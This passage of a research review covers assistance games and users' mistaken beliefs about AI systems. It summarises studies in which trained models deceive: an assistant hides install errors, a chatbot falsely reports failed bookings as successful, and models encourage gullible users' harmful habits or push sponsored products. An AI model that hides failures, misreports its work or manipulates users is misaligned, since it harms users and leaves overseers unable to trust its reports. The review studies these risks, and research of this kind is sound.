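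For example, suppose the train user chooses between two rail companies each week. The one that suits her is worth 5 points to her and the other 2, and each is equally likely to suit her. She can find out which one does with 1 point's worth of effort, or follow the AI's recommendation. The AI knows which company suits her, but its developer has trained it to maximise commission, and only one company pays commission, at 1 point a ticket. If she knows this, she checks for herself and gets 4 points, and the AI earns 0.5 on average. If she thinks the AI's advice is impartial, she follows it, and the AI always recommends the company that pays commission. The AI then earns 1 point and she averages 3.5.

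Many false beliefs are not exploitable. If she wrongly thinks the AI runs on a computer in Paris, nothing changes. If she wrongly thinks it forgets her past requests, she loses 2 points a journey by retyping them, but an AI that earns only commission gains nothing from this.

Exploitation in this sense is impossible if the AI's objective is the user's true payoff, because they share one score. The AI would have to score higher than it could if she believed the truth, while she scored lower. She can still lose points through a false belief, as in the memory example. The AI can also mislead her for her own benefit, as when it disguises a computer to learn what she likes. She might object to that as paternalistic, but her objection affects the payoff only if the designer included it.

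### A robot that brings one plate

*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) reverses the usual assistance game. The robot's objective differs from the human's from the start, and the robot knows both objectives. The human knows only her own and has to infer the robot's from its actions.

In the main example, a human and a robot set a table over two rounds. Each can bring up to two plates a round, but they can't both carry plates in the same round. Each earns a point for every plate on the table at the end. Bringing u plates in a round takes 0.2u² points off the robot's score or 0.25u² off the human's. A robot that wasn't trying to influence the human would bring two plates a round, but only one if its coefficient were above ⅓ instead of 0.2. A human who sees it bring one plate may therefore conclude that carrying is hard for it, and take over.

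The robot's best strategy depends on how it expects the human to learn. The table covers four possibilities. In the last two rows, she starts out fairly confident that carrying is only a small burden for the robot.

| What the robot assumes about the human | Robot's plates | Human's plates | Robot's payoff | Human's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She knows its objective ("Nash") | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
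| It can make her believe anything ("optimistic") | 0, then 0 | 2, then 2 | 4 | 2 |
| She knows it may try to influence her ("Bayesian") | 2, then 2 | 0, then 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| She thinks it isn't trying to influence her ("trusting") | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

The trusting human has an exploitable misunderstanding. Compared with the human who understands the robot's strategy, she loses 2 points so that the robot can gain 0.4, and the table ends up with three plates instead of four.

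Understanding the strategy doesn't always protect her. If she initially considers every cost coefficient from 0 to 1.5 equally likely, she earns 2 even if she is fully rational. She realises that a robot with a coefficient as low as 1/7 would bring a single plate to make her help. But the coefficients that fit what she saw still average 4/7, so she carries the rest. She does so because she has too little information about the robot's objective, not because she has a false belief about it.

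Misleading the human can also leave her better off. In a simulation, a human and a robot push a table towards a goal, and the human at first greatly underestimates how much weight the robot places on avoiding effort. The robot starts by pushing the table the wrong way, which convinces her that it places little weight on reaching the goal, and she takes over. This lowers both their costs compared with the Nash and optimistic strategies.

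Losey and Sadigh also tested ten volunteers, who used a keyboard to balance an upside-down pendulum on a cart. One robot always helped. The other was rewarded for the person's involvement as well as for balance, and it deliberately unbalanced the pendulum at the start. With the second robot, people worked the controls significantly more, but the pendulum stayed upright for less time. They felt they understood the two robots about equally well. Balance was a goal of both robots, but people's agreement that the robot wanted the pendulum upright was 5.60 on a seven-point scale for the first robot and 3.45 for the second.

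Whether the second robot exploited people depends on what they gained from their effort. Losey and Sadigh have rehabilitation in mind, where a robot that helps too much can slow a patient's recovery. The same trick would be exploitation if the person only wanted the pendulum balanced.

### How a misread signal creates a second objective

An assistant that is wrong about the user's payoff in effect pursues a different objective from the user's. This happened with the train user, when the assistant wrongly concluded from her full requests that she objected to its memory.

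Suppose the developer turns that conclusion into a fixed reward: 5 for a correct booking, minus 2 if she has to write in full, and minus 4 if the assistant uses its memory. A full request then scores 3 and a short one at most 1. If she learned about the memory, she would switch to short requests, so training on this reward favours an assistant that never mentions it and so preserves the false belief that caused the misreading. Her true payoff is 3 if the assistant keeps quiet and 5 if it tells her.

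Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, also infers a reward from people's comparisons of examples of the AI's behaviour, then trains the AI to maximise it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens if those people see only part of what the AI did.

In their model, an evaluator who sees o gives probability B(s | o) to each course of events s that might have produced it. If G(s) is the true value of s, she values what she sees at

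G_obs = the sum of B(s | o) × G(s) over all s.

She usually prefers the example with the higher G_obs, and more reliably when the difference is larger. The standard algorithm assumes she saw everything, so it treats G_obs as the true value and trains the AI to do whatever looks best to her.

In one of their examples, an AI has installed a driver, worth 1 point, and can then try to install a program called CUDA. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The AI can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure subtracts a further r points. The evaluator sees only a log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, she assigns probability p to a hidden failure and 1 − p to the AI never having tried. In the table, r is 1, and p and the chance of success are both ½.

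| What the AI does after installing the driver | True value | Value as it looks to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF therefore trains the AI to hide errors whenever p is below 5/(5 + r). To prevent that, this evaluator would have to be more than 83 percent sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which means that the AI looks better to her than it would under the best policy, and she overestimates its performance by more.

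Making the evaluator more suspicious doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose CUDA has only a 10 percent chance of success and p is 0.9. The AI should stop after the driver, which is worth 1. But to the suspicious evaluator, stopping looks like −4.4, so training favours an AI that tries CUDA with errors showing, which is worth −2.5 but makes clear that nothing is hidden. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the AI reduces how much the evaluator underestimates it but lowers the true value. They prove that if what the evaluator sees depends only on what happened, with no random noise, then any policy that RLHF favours over the truly best policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

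If the algorithm knew the evaluator's beliefs, it could correct for them. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated cases where standard RLHF had failed, and the AI learned the best policy in three. In the fourth case, shown in the table, it still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI was suppressing errors, so the AI can't learn from her feedback how she would value each situation separately. Lang and colleagues attributed one of the three successes to luck, because a similar ambiguity remained. If no such ambiguity remains, a small error about her beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values.

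The gap would also close if the evaluator knew the AI's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, because she could then work out its true average value without seeing anything. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic.

### Training on users' approval

A developer could train on ratings from users instead of paid evaluators. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did this with simulated users who gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Their main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in almost all cases.

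In one setting, a user asks the model to book a trip and the booking tool fails, but only the model sees the error. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the failure. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip, for example by bringing up the weather.

In another setting, users discussed problems such as drinking or gambling with a chatbot therapist. Williams and colleagues made a small share of these users gullible, so that they gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged the habit. Even when only 2 percent of users were gullible, the model learned to recognise them and exploit their trust by encouraging the habit, while giving everyone else proper advice. Tests on ordinary users would miss this behaviour, and standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and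 toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

The countermeasures worked poorly. Safety examples did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up 75 percent of the training data, but they improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Williams and colleagues also had a second AI remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false claims about bookings, but the model instead learned to steer users away from booking. Users may never suspect this steering, whereas a traveller told of a false booking will eventually discover that there is no ticket.

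These experiments show that such behaviour can arise, not how common it is. The users were simulated, the booking tool always failed, and the largest model had 27 billion parameters.

Some evidence comes from real users. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might distort a user's beliefs, judge her moral questions for her or make personal decisions in her place. A severe risk of distorted beliefs was more common than a severe risk of the other two problems, but it appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Among rated conversations, however, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these problems received more thumbs-up than average. A model trained to score responses for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness also sometimes gave the more problematic response a higher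 score.

Some people may really want an AI to decide for them, so high ratings don't prove that the users were mistaken. In one group of about fifty cases, however, people sent their partners or relatives messages the AI had drafted, and many regretted it immediately. Some wrote, "It wasn't me." Training on ratings given before the regret would reward the AI for those drafts.

### Models with something to sell

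A company can also give an AI a second objective directly, by asking it to promote a product. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored". The last column of the table shows the average share of the books people named as promoted that were actually sponsored. People who noticed no bias were scored as zero.

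| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot persuaded | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot persuaded, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot persuaded and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The seller clearly gains, but the harm to the buyer is harder to see because the sponsored books were no worse on average than the others. People who had talked with a persuasive chatbot kept their book about as often as everyone else when offered a dollar instead. After Salvi and colleagues explained the experiment, the share of this group who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points, which could mean that some people now valued the book less or that they disliked having been steered.

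The harm is clearer when the sponsored product costs more. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) follows up an earlier study in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after mild encouragement from the company running the chat. A traveller who thinks the recommendation is impartial overpays, and the company profits from her mistake.

### Would the user find out?

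A user might lose such a belief if someone warned her what the AI is doing, if she learned from experience, or if competitors won her over by treating her better.

Warnings do work in theory if they are exact. In a model from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), two users lean in opposite directions and an AI shifts its advice by β towards each one's view. Each user expects a shift of β̂ and subtracts it. If their views start a distance Δμ apart and each gives the advice weight w, the advice changes that distance on average by

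w × (2(β − β̂) − Δμ).

Users who know the true β move closer together, just as they would with impartial advice. If they underestimate β by more than half of Δμ, the advice moves them further apart.

A vaguer warning leaves some of the problem in place. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a perfectly rational user who discusses a yes-or-no question with a chatbot for 100 rounds. Each round, she states an opinion and the chatbot reports one fact. With probability π, the chatbot picks whatever best supports her opinion, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise, it reports a random true fact. If she thinks the chatbot is always impartial, her chance of becoming 99 percent sure of the wrong answer rises from almost nothing when π is 0 to one half when π is 1.

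Chandra and colleagues then told the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic, but not how much. This made false certainty much rarer, but when π was between 0.1 and 0.5 it was still more common than with an impartial chatbot. At higher values she noticed the flattery and stopped relying on what the chatbot said. A chatbot that reported only true facts, but chose them to please her, misled the informed user more often than one that made things up, probably because its bias was harder to detect.

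If the informed user starts at even odds, Bayes' rule implies that she will become 99 percent sure of the wrong answer in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. But this limit holds only if she knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, which is far more than she would learn from a warning label. In the e-book experiment, the labels and warning made no statistically significant difference to how many people chose a sponsored book.

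A user who believes that an AI's advice is impartial has no reason to protect herself, even when doing so would take very little effort. In *Just Ask for a Table*, adding a short request to the prompt cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models.

Experience helps most when the AI's influence is visible. Some people notice sycophancy in ordinary use, and those whose online discussions appear in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) blamed it on how companies train chatbots or on a business decision to keep users engaged. But in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), only seven of the 24 people who used both a sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one could describe the difference.

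A robot that influences people by acting unpredictably tends to lose their trust over time, which gives its designer a reason to limit this behavior. However, *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) treats influence and trust as a trade-off that the robot can manage, keeping the influence it needs without losing the person's trust. A system that tracks trust in this way could also keep its exploitation below the level that would make the person stop using it.

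Competition could protect a user because she can leave a provider that exploits her. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) shows that rivalry between AI providers can bring users close to the best possible outcome under ideal conditions, and gives some guarantees for users who are not fully rational. But users may need to know a lot about the providers they choose between. In a related model in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), providers first commit to rules for how their AI will converse, and users then choose a provider. In the version where every user gets the same AI, those rules are public. A user with an exploitable misunderstanding is wrong about such a rule, so she may stay with the provider that exploits her. If she chooses by how satisfied she feels after each conversation, the ratings in Sharma and colleagues' data suggest that competition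 could favour the AI that serves her worse.

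## What people believe about the AI systems they use

The standard theory assumes that the human has correct beliefs about the assistant's abilities, its prior and its updating rule. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption on real users, mostly by asking them what an AI system will do or whether its answer is right. These questions measure first-order beliefs, which are about the system itself. The theory also depends on higher-order beliefs, such as what a user thinks the assistant has concluded about her, but there is much less evidence about those.

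### What the system can do

People can't try a chatbot on every question before relying on it, so they generalise from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of this, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. They didn't revise it for most random pairs of questions, so the survey mostly used pairs likely to change people's estimates.

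Vafa and colleagues then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict these revisions. They used it to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well people's expectations would match each of eight models' performance. GPT-4 scored highest of the eight, at 0.569, for a user who relies on a model whenever she thinks it is more likely right than wrong. It scored lowest, at 0.379, for a user who wants to be 99 percent sure, while the much weaker Alpaca scored 0.392. They conclude that a few good answers from a strong model can make people overconfident about the rest.

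That reversal is now mostly of historical interest. The difference at 99 percent is small, the beliefs are BERT's predictions of what people would think, and today's models are far more capable than GPT-4. But a more capable model can still give more wrong answers if its user overestimates what it can do. Suppose a model can do only arithmetic, and its user knows this and asks it nothing else. Its successor can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. If she assumes it can do all three and asks about each equally often, a third of its answers are wrong, although it is at least as good as the old model on every question.

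Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest that people generalise badly because they assume that what is hard for people is hard for an AI. On 414 school mathematics problems, ChatGPT 3.5 got 82 percent right and people 67 percent, but the problems people found hard were not the ones the AI failed. The 911 participants who predicted its answers still expected it to do worse on the problems that people found harder. Difficulty affected their predictions about half as much as it affected those of 222 others, who predicted a person's answers.

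Experience didn't always correct people's mistaken beliefs about the AI. In a further experiment, 117 people repeatedly chose whether to give a problem to a human or to the AI, and saw whether the answer was right. Humans did better on the easy problems (78 percent correct against the AI's 66) and the AI did better on the hard ones (66 percent against 23), so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard ones. After 60 choices, 34 percent of those whose AI had a name and a human manner chose it for both kinds of problem, compared with 15 percent of those whose AI was presented as a black box. Dreyfuss and Raux explain the mistake as a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Someone who thinks ability is a single quantity sees the AI do better on hard problems and concludes that it must be better at easy ones too.

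In another experiment, 905 current or expecting parents saw useless answers from a real parenting chatbot. Of the parents who saw answers that a reasonable person might have given after misunderstanding the question, 49 percent later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles. Of those who saw answers based on stranger misunderstandings, 39 percent did.

A newer experiment casts some doubt on how much more errors on easy tasks reduce people's use of AI than errors on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 US adults watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error,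 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 when they were on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The easy errors did lower people's general expectations of AI more than the hard ones.

The number of errors also had only a weak effect on the bids. Someone who took the tool's success rate at face value and didn't mind risk would have bid 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. Participants had to write their own prompts, though, so they may have bid low because they doubted their ability to do so.

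### What it would choose for them

An assistant often has to make choices where the right answer depends on the user. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) reports a January 2025 experiment in which 300 people made nine economic decisions and then predicted what an AI, GPT-4o, would choose on a user's behalf. When deciding how many of 100 tokens to give a stranger, people gave 27 on average and expected the AI to give 32, but it gave 49. On a bet with a 35 percent chance of tripling the stake, they wagered 32 tokens and expected the AI to wager 36, but it wagered 12. In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose.

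People also expected the AI to share their tastes. Someone who gave the stranger 10 tokens more than average expected the AI to give about 3.5 more. People with more experience of AI were no more accurate at predicting its choices. A second group of 300 predicted other people's choices instead. They projected their own tastes to a similar degree, but their average predictions were much closer to the truth.

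When a user underestimates an AI's bias, improving the AI can leave her worse off, as He and colleagues prove in a model. Suppose the right choice varies around a known default with a variance of 1, and the user's loss is the square of the distance between the choice made and the right one. If she always picks the default, she loses 1 on average. An AI always misses by 6, but she notices only a fifth of this bias and thinks it misses by 1.2. She therefore expects to lose 1.2² = 1.44 by using it and keeps to the default. If the developer reduces the AI's error to 4, she expects to lose only 0.8² = 0.64. Unless she can easily work out the right choice herself, she hands the decision to the AI and loses 16.

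Newer models may choose differently from GPT-4o, but He and colleagues expect people to keep projecting their own tastes onto AI, since this doesn't depend on what the AI really chooses. In an assistance game, this projection could distort how people teach the assistant. Someone who wants the tall block shape might assume that the assistant favors that shape too, and so wrongly think it safe to put her block beside the column. But the experiment measured people's predictions of choices, so it doesn't show that they misjudge an assistant's beliefs in this way.

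### Whether its answers are right

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. In the first experiment, 122 participants each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The table shows how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. The middle column uses the probability the model gave to its answer, which participants couldn't see.

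| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | Participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. In a second experiment with 179 people, longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at spotting errors. Participants were less confident when an answer began with words such as "I am not sure".

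The conditions were hard for participants, few of whom had expert knowledge. Many of the questions were difficult for the models, so between 37 and 50 percent of the answers were wrong. The models are also old. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews measurements of models' confidence on realistic factual questions and finds scores clustered between 0.70 and 0.85. A user who knew exactly how confident a model was would therefore still miss many errors. The review doesn't show whether people have become better at judging answers.

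Steyvers and colleagues asked participants how likely a model's answer was to be correct, which, despite the paper's title, does not measure what people think the model believes. A participant who gave a low estimate could have thought the model was unsure, or that it was sure but wrong. The distinction matters in conversation, where a user may assume that an assistant has understood because it didn't ask a question. That assumption would often have been wrong for GPT-5.1 in Bila and colleagues' building task.

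### What it remembers and learns from

Some real users share the train user's belief that the assistant forgets. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) reports that a substantial group of its participants thought a chatbot's memory lasts only as long as one conversation. One said that it "exists in the same dialogue, but not across dialogues." Others thought memory was part of the model's training data, or a process that actively handles information, and many admitted that they didn't understand it.

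These beliefs affect what people do. Some start a new chat to clear a bad instruction, which won't work if the system has saved it. Saved material can be personal. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) gives an example of a ChatGPT memory entry recording that a user relies heavily on ChatGPT's advice because she has limited access to her doctors and little money. In an assistance game, such an entry would shape the assistant's prior for that user. The theory requires her to calculate that prior, which she can't do if she doesn't know the entry exists.

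People are generally suspicious about training on their chats but often mistaken about the details. Participants in a survey reported in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) on average disagreed that their chats would stay private. Their doubt was reasonable, since *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) found that every developer it examined used chats for training by default. But *Beyond PII* (2025) cites a study by Malki and colleagues in which many people had wrong expectations about what happens when they opt out of training or delete their data.

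People can also fail to notice that information is missing. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) describes a study in which 34 people each compared a manipulative chatbot response with a neutral one in 11 scenarios. They recognised the manipulation in 83 percent of cases overall, but in only 44 percent when the manipulative response was vague about where training data came from. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly did not consistently do better.

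Giving feedback can have an effect the user doesn't intend. According to *Position* (2025), a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in Anthropic's chatbot counted as consent to use the conversation for training, even if the user had opted out. Someone who clicked to complain about one answer could have released the whole conversation for training. That was the policy in October 2025 and may have changed.

### What an agent will do without asking

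Users of AI agents that edit files and run commands also need to know when the agent will stop and ask. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The participants used agents at work, so they should know more than most users. They often understood what they could see, such as outputs, logs and changes to files, but were less clear about how the agent made decisions and what it did with their data.

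An agent's limits can be hard to understand partly because they come in several forms. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) points out that a limit could be a written instruction that the model rereads each time it acts, a sandbox that might not protect a particular file, or just a pattern the user has noticed in the agent's behaviour. A user who has seen an agent ask before deleting files may not know which of these made it ask, and therefore may not know whether it will ask next time.

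The agent can misread the user's answers too. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, and that someone who rejects one action may still be happy with the overall approach. They cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. An agent that treated those approvals as preferences would learn the wrong goal.

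Refusals are just as ambiguous. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people became significantly less willing to grant permissions after an agent made a mistake. A user may refuse access to her calendar because she thinks the agent is incompetent, and the agent may wrongly infer that she wants to keep it private.

### How it interprets feedback

The clearest evidence that people choose actions to influence what a machine learns about them comes from a music recommender experiment in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024). The experimenters recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657. Each participant listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. Before the second, the experimenters told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to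 how long they listened to each song. They gave a third group no such information. All three groups heard randomly chosen songs.

The group told about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 in the group told about listening time. After adjusting for behaviour in the first session, the first group rated about three more songs than the group given no information, and the second about three fewer. The instructions about listening time didn't mention ratings, so people must already have believed that ratings normally count. Average listening time did not change significantly.

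Half the participants also expected personal recommendations at the end, and they rated 3.6 more songs on average than the others. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of all participants said they tried to influence the recommendations they get on real platforms. Some ignored things they liked so that they wouldn't see too many similar ones.

Many people therefore behave at least partly like the pedagogic human, even when nobody has asked them to teach. In the data that Milli and Dragan used, by contrast, participants were told explicitly that someone would learn from them. But the participants in Cen and colleagues' experiment got their beliefs about the algorithm from the researchers, so the experiment can't show how accurate users' own beliefs are. It also didn't test whether the extra ratings would have helped an algorithm learn. The results for recommenders may not carry over well to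 chatbots, because a chatbot user can say what she wants.

Someone who skips a song she likes so that the algorithm won't infer that she wants more of the same has a belief about how it interprets her behaviour. A pedagogic human needs this kind of higher-order belief with a literal assistant. With a pragmatic assistant, she also needs to expect it to look for a message in her actions. Otherwise, she may not realise how much it will read into an ordinary action. Cen and colleagues did not ask whether participants thought the algorithm took their strategies into account.

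*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) cites earlier research in which users recognised that an AI has different information from theirs and tried to understand its perspective. The theory requires far more than this. In the update example, the human had to know that the assistant asks only about edition A, and the assistant had to know that she knew. Experimenters could test this by giving people that game and asking what they infer from the assistant's question, then what they think the assistant expects them to infer.

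## Making the rules known, or needing them less

A developer whose users are wrong about the rules could explain the rules to them, or let each user and the assistant work out a convention by trial and error. The developer could also stop assuming that the user and the assistant start from the same prior, or build an assistant that works acceptably well with people who never learn the rules.

### Explaining only the difference

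Users don't want to hear everything about how an assistant works. Model reconciliation, a method from automated planning research, selects what to explain. As *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes it, the machine compares its own model of a task with the user's and gives her the smallest set of corrections that will let her accept its plan. If the train user is wrong only about the memory, the assistant would explain just that, in one sentence.

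With the original method, which Chakraborti and colleagues published in 2017, the user no longer needs to know the assistant's model in advance, but the assistant needs to know hers. A 2018 method relaxes this requirement by producing one explanation that suits several possible users. The explanation has to include every correction that any of them might need, and it may still fail to correct a mistake the designer didn't foresee.

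Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, let the user's own question reveal the difference. Their robot is an arm mounted on a wheelchair, for people with severe motor impairments. The user steers the arm, and the robot offers to complete actions such as grasping a cup. If it doesn't offer the action she wants, she asks why. A language model picks out the action and the object from her question, then runs up to four checks:

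1. Is the object in the robot's database? If not, the robot tells her that it doesn't know the object.
2. Can the robot already do what she wants? If so, it tells her that there is no obstacle.
3. Has the robot located the object in the room? If not, it tells her so.
4. Is a precondition missing? To pour from a bottle, for example, the robot must first be holding it. If no precondition is missing, the robot tells her that nobody has trained it to do this.

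The user can then correct the robot. If its records show a closed microwave and she says the microwave is open, the system changes the record. If the robot has overlooked a cup, the system may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If the robot still misses the cup, the system adds it because she says it is there. This makes her the authority on what is in the room, so she can introduce an error if she is mistaken. She can't teach the robot new objects or skills this way, and teaching those often takes an expert.

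Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded situations, running each three times. Its explanations were correct every time the problem was an object the robot hadn't located, and 79 percent of the time when a precondition was missing. Its suggestions for fixing the problem were correct 78 percent of the time. A model given the same photographs but not the robot's records did considerably worse on all three measures. Some errors came from odd names in the database, such as "ikea_bagganas", a kitchen cabinet's product name that the language model sometimes misread as an IKEA bag. Adding a small dictionary of such names raised the accuracy of explanations for missing preconditions from 79 to 92 percent.

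These figures measure how well the system explains the robot's records, not whether it corrects anyone's beliefs. The experimenters operated the real robot themselves and left a user study for later. The method also depends on the user noticing that something is wrong. The train user who is sure her assistant forgets gets a correct booking every week, so she has nothing to ask about. The four checks cover objects and actions, but not what the robot infers from the user's behaviour.

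### A better-informed user can make more mistakes

In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write a cover letter with an AI that suggested the next sentence. The participants had little experience with such tools. One group watched a video about how to use the assistant, and the other watched a longer one that also explained how the assistant works. The experimenters planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the suggestions.

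The second group understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more errors. They also accepted more flawed suggestions relative to letter length. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they requested, accepted or edited suggestions, or in the relevance, flow and tone of their letters.

Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system may have made people trust it too much. The evidence for this is thin, because their analysis of the flawed suggestions was exploratory and the difference went the other way in a pilot with eight people. In the pilot, flawed suggestions made up 22 percent of those accepted by people who knew only how to use the assistant, and 11 percent of those accepted by people who understood how it worked. Knowing how a program generates sentences also doesn't help anyone spot a spelling mistake. Explaining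 a convention might work better, because it tells the user what to do next.

### How many users have to understand the message

The electronic mail game suggests announcing a convention once, as reliably as possible, without asking for a chain of confirmations. But showing the message on the screen isn't enough, because it counts as received only once the user understands it.

The update example shows how much this matters. An assistant that asks only about edition A earns 1/2 with a user who knows its policy and 1/6 with a user who doesn't. Without any announcement, it can ask about both editions and earn 1/3 with users who take the question at face value. Suppose the developer announces the better policy, a share p of users understand the announcement, and the assistant can't tell which ones. The average is then

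p × 1/2 + (1 − p) × 1/6 = 1/6 + p/3,

which is more than 1/3 only if p is above one half. If 90 percent of users understand, the average rises to 0.47. If only 40 percent do, it falls to 0.30, and the developer would have done better to announce nothing and keep asking about both.

### Learning a convention by playing

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' learning algorithms don't need an announcement, and they work even if the human's goal changes from one round to the next. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by assistance regret:

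α × (the most that any fixed pair of policies would have earned) − (what the players actually earned).

The guarantee holds only for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. An α of 1 would mean comparing with two players who had coordinated perfectly from the start.

To see where this number comes from, suppose the human has five buttons that do nothing except send a signal. The assistant can cook a thousand dishes, each of which satisfies some of her possible cravings, and every craving is equally likely. She can press whichever button gets her the best dish for her craving, so finding the best pair of policies means choosing a dish for each button. Suppose we choose the dishes one at a time, always adding the one that satisfies the most remaining cravings. Each step closes at least a fifth of the gap to the best possible choice of five dishes, so after five steps at most (4/5)⁵, or 33 percent, of the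 gap remains. With k buttons, this method achieves at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best value, and that fraction falls towards 1 − 1/e as k grows. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a more elaborate method that also handles actions with rewards of their own.

They prove that no efficient method can guarantee more. The proof translates a known hard problem, maximum coverage, into an assistance game. In maximum coverage, we choose k sets from a collection so that together they contain as many elements as possible. Uriel Feige showed in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the best value is NP-hard. In the translation, the elements become goals, the sets become the assistant's actions, and the human gets k signals. The limit therefore applies even if a single planner controls both players. It is a limit on computing time, so it matters only in large games. The game with the red and blue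 buttons has 16 pairs of policies, and a computer could check them all. A game with ten goals and five actions for each player has about 30 billion pairs.

Without a planner, the players have to learn separately. For each human action, the assistant records which responses have been earning the most. The human uses her past goals to calculate a good pair of policies, then plays her half of it. She relies on the assistant to discover the other half, which it does because playing that half earns rewards. Each time she changes her plan, the assistant has to relearn its responses, so her algorithm rarely changes it.

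A shared random string makes this faster by giving the players the same code before play begins. When the human changes her plan, she plays the sequence of actions that stands for the new assistant policy, and the assistant adopts that policy immediately instead of finding it by trial and error. The players still need no common prior, but they now need common knowledge of the code.

Both versions need a very large number of rounds before their guarantees become useful. In the two-button example, with one point for each correct object, we can include the logarithms and the numbers of actions in the bounds and set the unknown constant to 1. Without a code, the guarantee then becomes useful only after more than 250 million rounds. With a code, it takes about two million. The algorithms may learn much faster than their worst-case bounds, but the theorems give no useful guarantee over the number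 of rounds a person would play.

The guarantee also requires that the human's goals don't depend on what happened in earlier rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that if an adversary can choose each goal after seeing the earlier rounds, the players may keep losing points however long they play. With three goals and two signals, the loss can be at least 1/6 of a point per round. Real goals do depend on the past, since someone who has just eaten pasta may want something else, but she isn't deliberately choosing the dish the assistant is worst at guessing.

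### Would a person follow the human's algorithm?

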